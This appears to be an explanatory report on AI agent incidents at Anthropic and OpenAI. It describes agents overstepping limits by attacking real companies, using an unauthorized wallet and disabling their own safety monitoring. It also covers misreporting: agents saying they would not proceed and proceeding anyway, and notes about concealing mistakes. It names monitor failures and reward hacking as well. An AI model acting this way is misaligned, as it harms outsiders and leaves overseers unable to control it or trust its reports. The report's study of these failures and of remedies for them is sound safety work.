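The internal research model is harder to classify as mistaken or misaligned. In its original session, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and stopped attacking when it recognized a company's name. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original session alone makes the model look more careful than it was.

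The four incidents show no clear sign of a goal beyond the exercise. The models kept looking for the secret, did not hide their actions and did not coordinate with other agents. The reruns are limited evidence, though, because they started from sessions that already contained the model's earlier behaviour, which may have encouraged more of the same. In longer reruns, another model also simulated the tools' replies. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate the incidents.

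### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked, in the same session, who had authorized it and whether that authorization covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

Mythos 5 also answered differently depending on its audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

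Anthropic gave the incident records to newer models as if the actions were their own, and asked about bias in the reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted to bias almost every time, although another model had done the reasoning. A model can evidently produce a convincing confession by reading a record and answering a leading question. The apology Baude received for his deleted lecture notes could have arisen the same way.

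A model's statements about what it would do are no more reliable. The internal research model gave 300 answers, 225 of which stated that it would not proceed against a real target. In 210 of those 225 cases it proceeded anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because no question has prompted it. But one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning reveals about potential misbehaviour.

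Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. The translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them. The edited reruns deserve at least as much weight on motive, because they measure what the model does and don't depend on its account of itself.

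### Two meanings of "misaligned"

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that misalignment canonically means an agent pursuing "a goal of its own", and that it did not currently see this in practice. Six months later it called four incidents misaligned. The two statements are compatible because the September assessment also found no goals beyond the assigned task, but Anthropic was now using the word more broadly. Most of this behaviour would have counted as overeager or mistaken under the March definitions.

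However, the March categories fit Mythos 5 badly. The model showed no hostility to anyone, but it repeatedly explained away signs that it was affecting outsiders, which is worse than too much initiative. The March statement also relied on a search that had missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January but which Anthropic didn't find until August. The company admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

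OpenAI uses "misalignment" even more broadly. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its developer documentation, describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences matter, so an honest misreading could trigger it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in how users respond to a model, so Emily's complaint about her inbox might count as one.

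The broad meaning can be useful in practice because a developer often can't tell why an agent overstepped, and the damage is the same whatever the reason. Milder faults can also lead to worse ones. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means scoring well on flawed tasks without doing what they were meant to test. In a simplified simulation, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while the production models never did.

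But when "misaligned" covers both a misread email and deliberate sabotage, the public learns very little from the word about which occurred. Most readers will think of sabotage when they see a headline about "misaligned agents", and a count of misalignment incidents could rise simply because a company has started recording misunderstandings.

Recording what the agent knew separately from what it hid would be more informative. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and on what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five cases involve elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

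### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI began publishing cases under a voluntary framework in September, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. By 16 October it had published 19, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered some only months later.

Several cases of overstepping are hard to explain as misunderstandings, because the model wrote down its doubts. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. It wrote more than once that this might be unethical, then continued. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and wrote that it might not have permission to use the wallet. It then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and made a payment to complete its task.

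The cases that most resemble an agent pursuing its own goal come from training. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes an unreleased Astra model that 27 times left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints and not be subservient to humans. The notes are worrying, but Forlini mentions no harmful action that resulted, and a model can write such notes without having a lasting aim. GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes, which would serve a hidden goal but would equally help get its work accepted.

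In two further cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no "satisfying explanation" yet, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Training could explain much of this persistence. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program does not detect cheating, it rewards the result and makes cheating more likely next time. In the hospital case, the automatic grader marked only some of the model's answers correct, and it did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data.

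The 19 cases can't show how common this behavior is, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company didn't disclose that agents had taken over a German wiki, on the grounds that the incident was similar to ones it had already shared. OpenAI commented after outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits.

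### Pressing on in ordinary work

Anthropic thinks its incidents are unlikely to recur in everyday use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own tests only partly support this. Anthropic gave models software, data and system-administration jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but Opus 5 tried in only 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

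These rates apply to impossible jobs, and an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. But a user can easily set an impossible job by accident, for instance by asking for a report based on a file the agent isn't allowed to open. Long tasks also give a persistent agent more chances to overstep. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed.

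### What clearer instructions can fix

If an agent oversteps because it has misunderstood, telling it more about what it may do should help. A single note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely. In a UK AI Security Institute exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while it had live internet access. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed, and the institute named this as a potential contributing cause. The scope statements in OverEager-Gen's short coding tasks also suggest that telling agents more helps.

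Instructions are less effective when an agent is already pushing ahead with its task. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent message, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Its session ran to almost 1,900 actions, so a limit stated once at the start would have been unlikely to stop it. A harness could repeat the limit before every risky step, but it would first have to recognize those steps, and if it could do that, it might as well block them.

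Giving an agent permission to fail may work better than adding another prohibition. The internal research model gave up readily when it had a way to do so, and a working way to give up might well have prevented the Opus 4.6 incident. Timing also matters, because the internal model gave up in only 40% of reruns when it was offered the option after it had begun debating whether the internet was real. A user can try something similar by adding "if you can't do this within these limits, stop and tell me", though nobody has tested that sentence on everyday requests.

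Developers can also train models to stop at legitimate obstacles. Anthropic has built training tasks in which the model meets such an obstacle and earns a reward only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and its staff found the resulting model much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. This suggests that users may prefer a persistent agent until it persists in something it shouldn't, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an agent oversteps.

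Limits outside the model don't depend on its motive, but a checker such as auto mode still has to recognize which actions to block. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The last figure may be low because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. Isolating the exercises from the internet, as their designers intended, would probably have prevented all four incidents.
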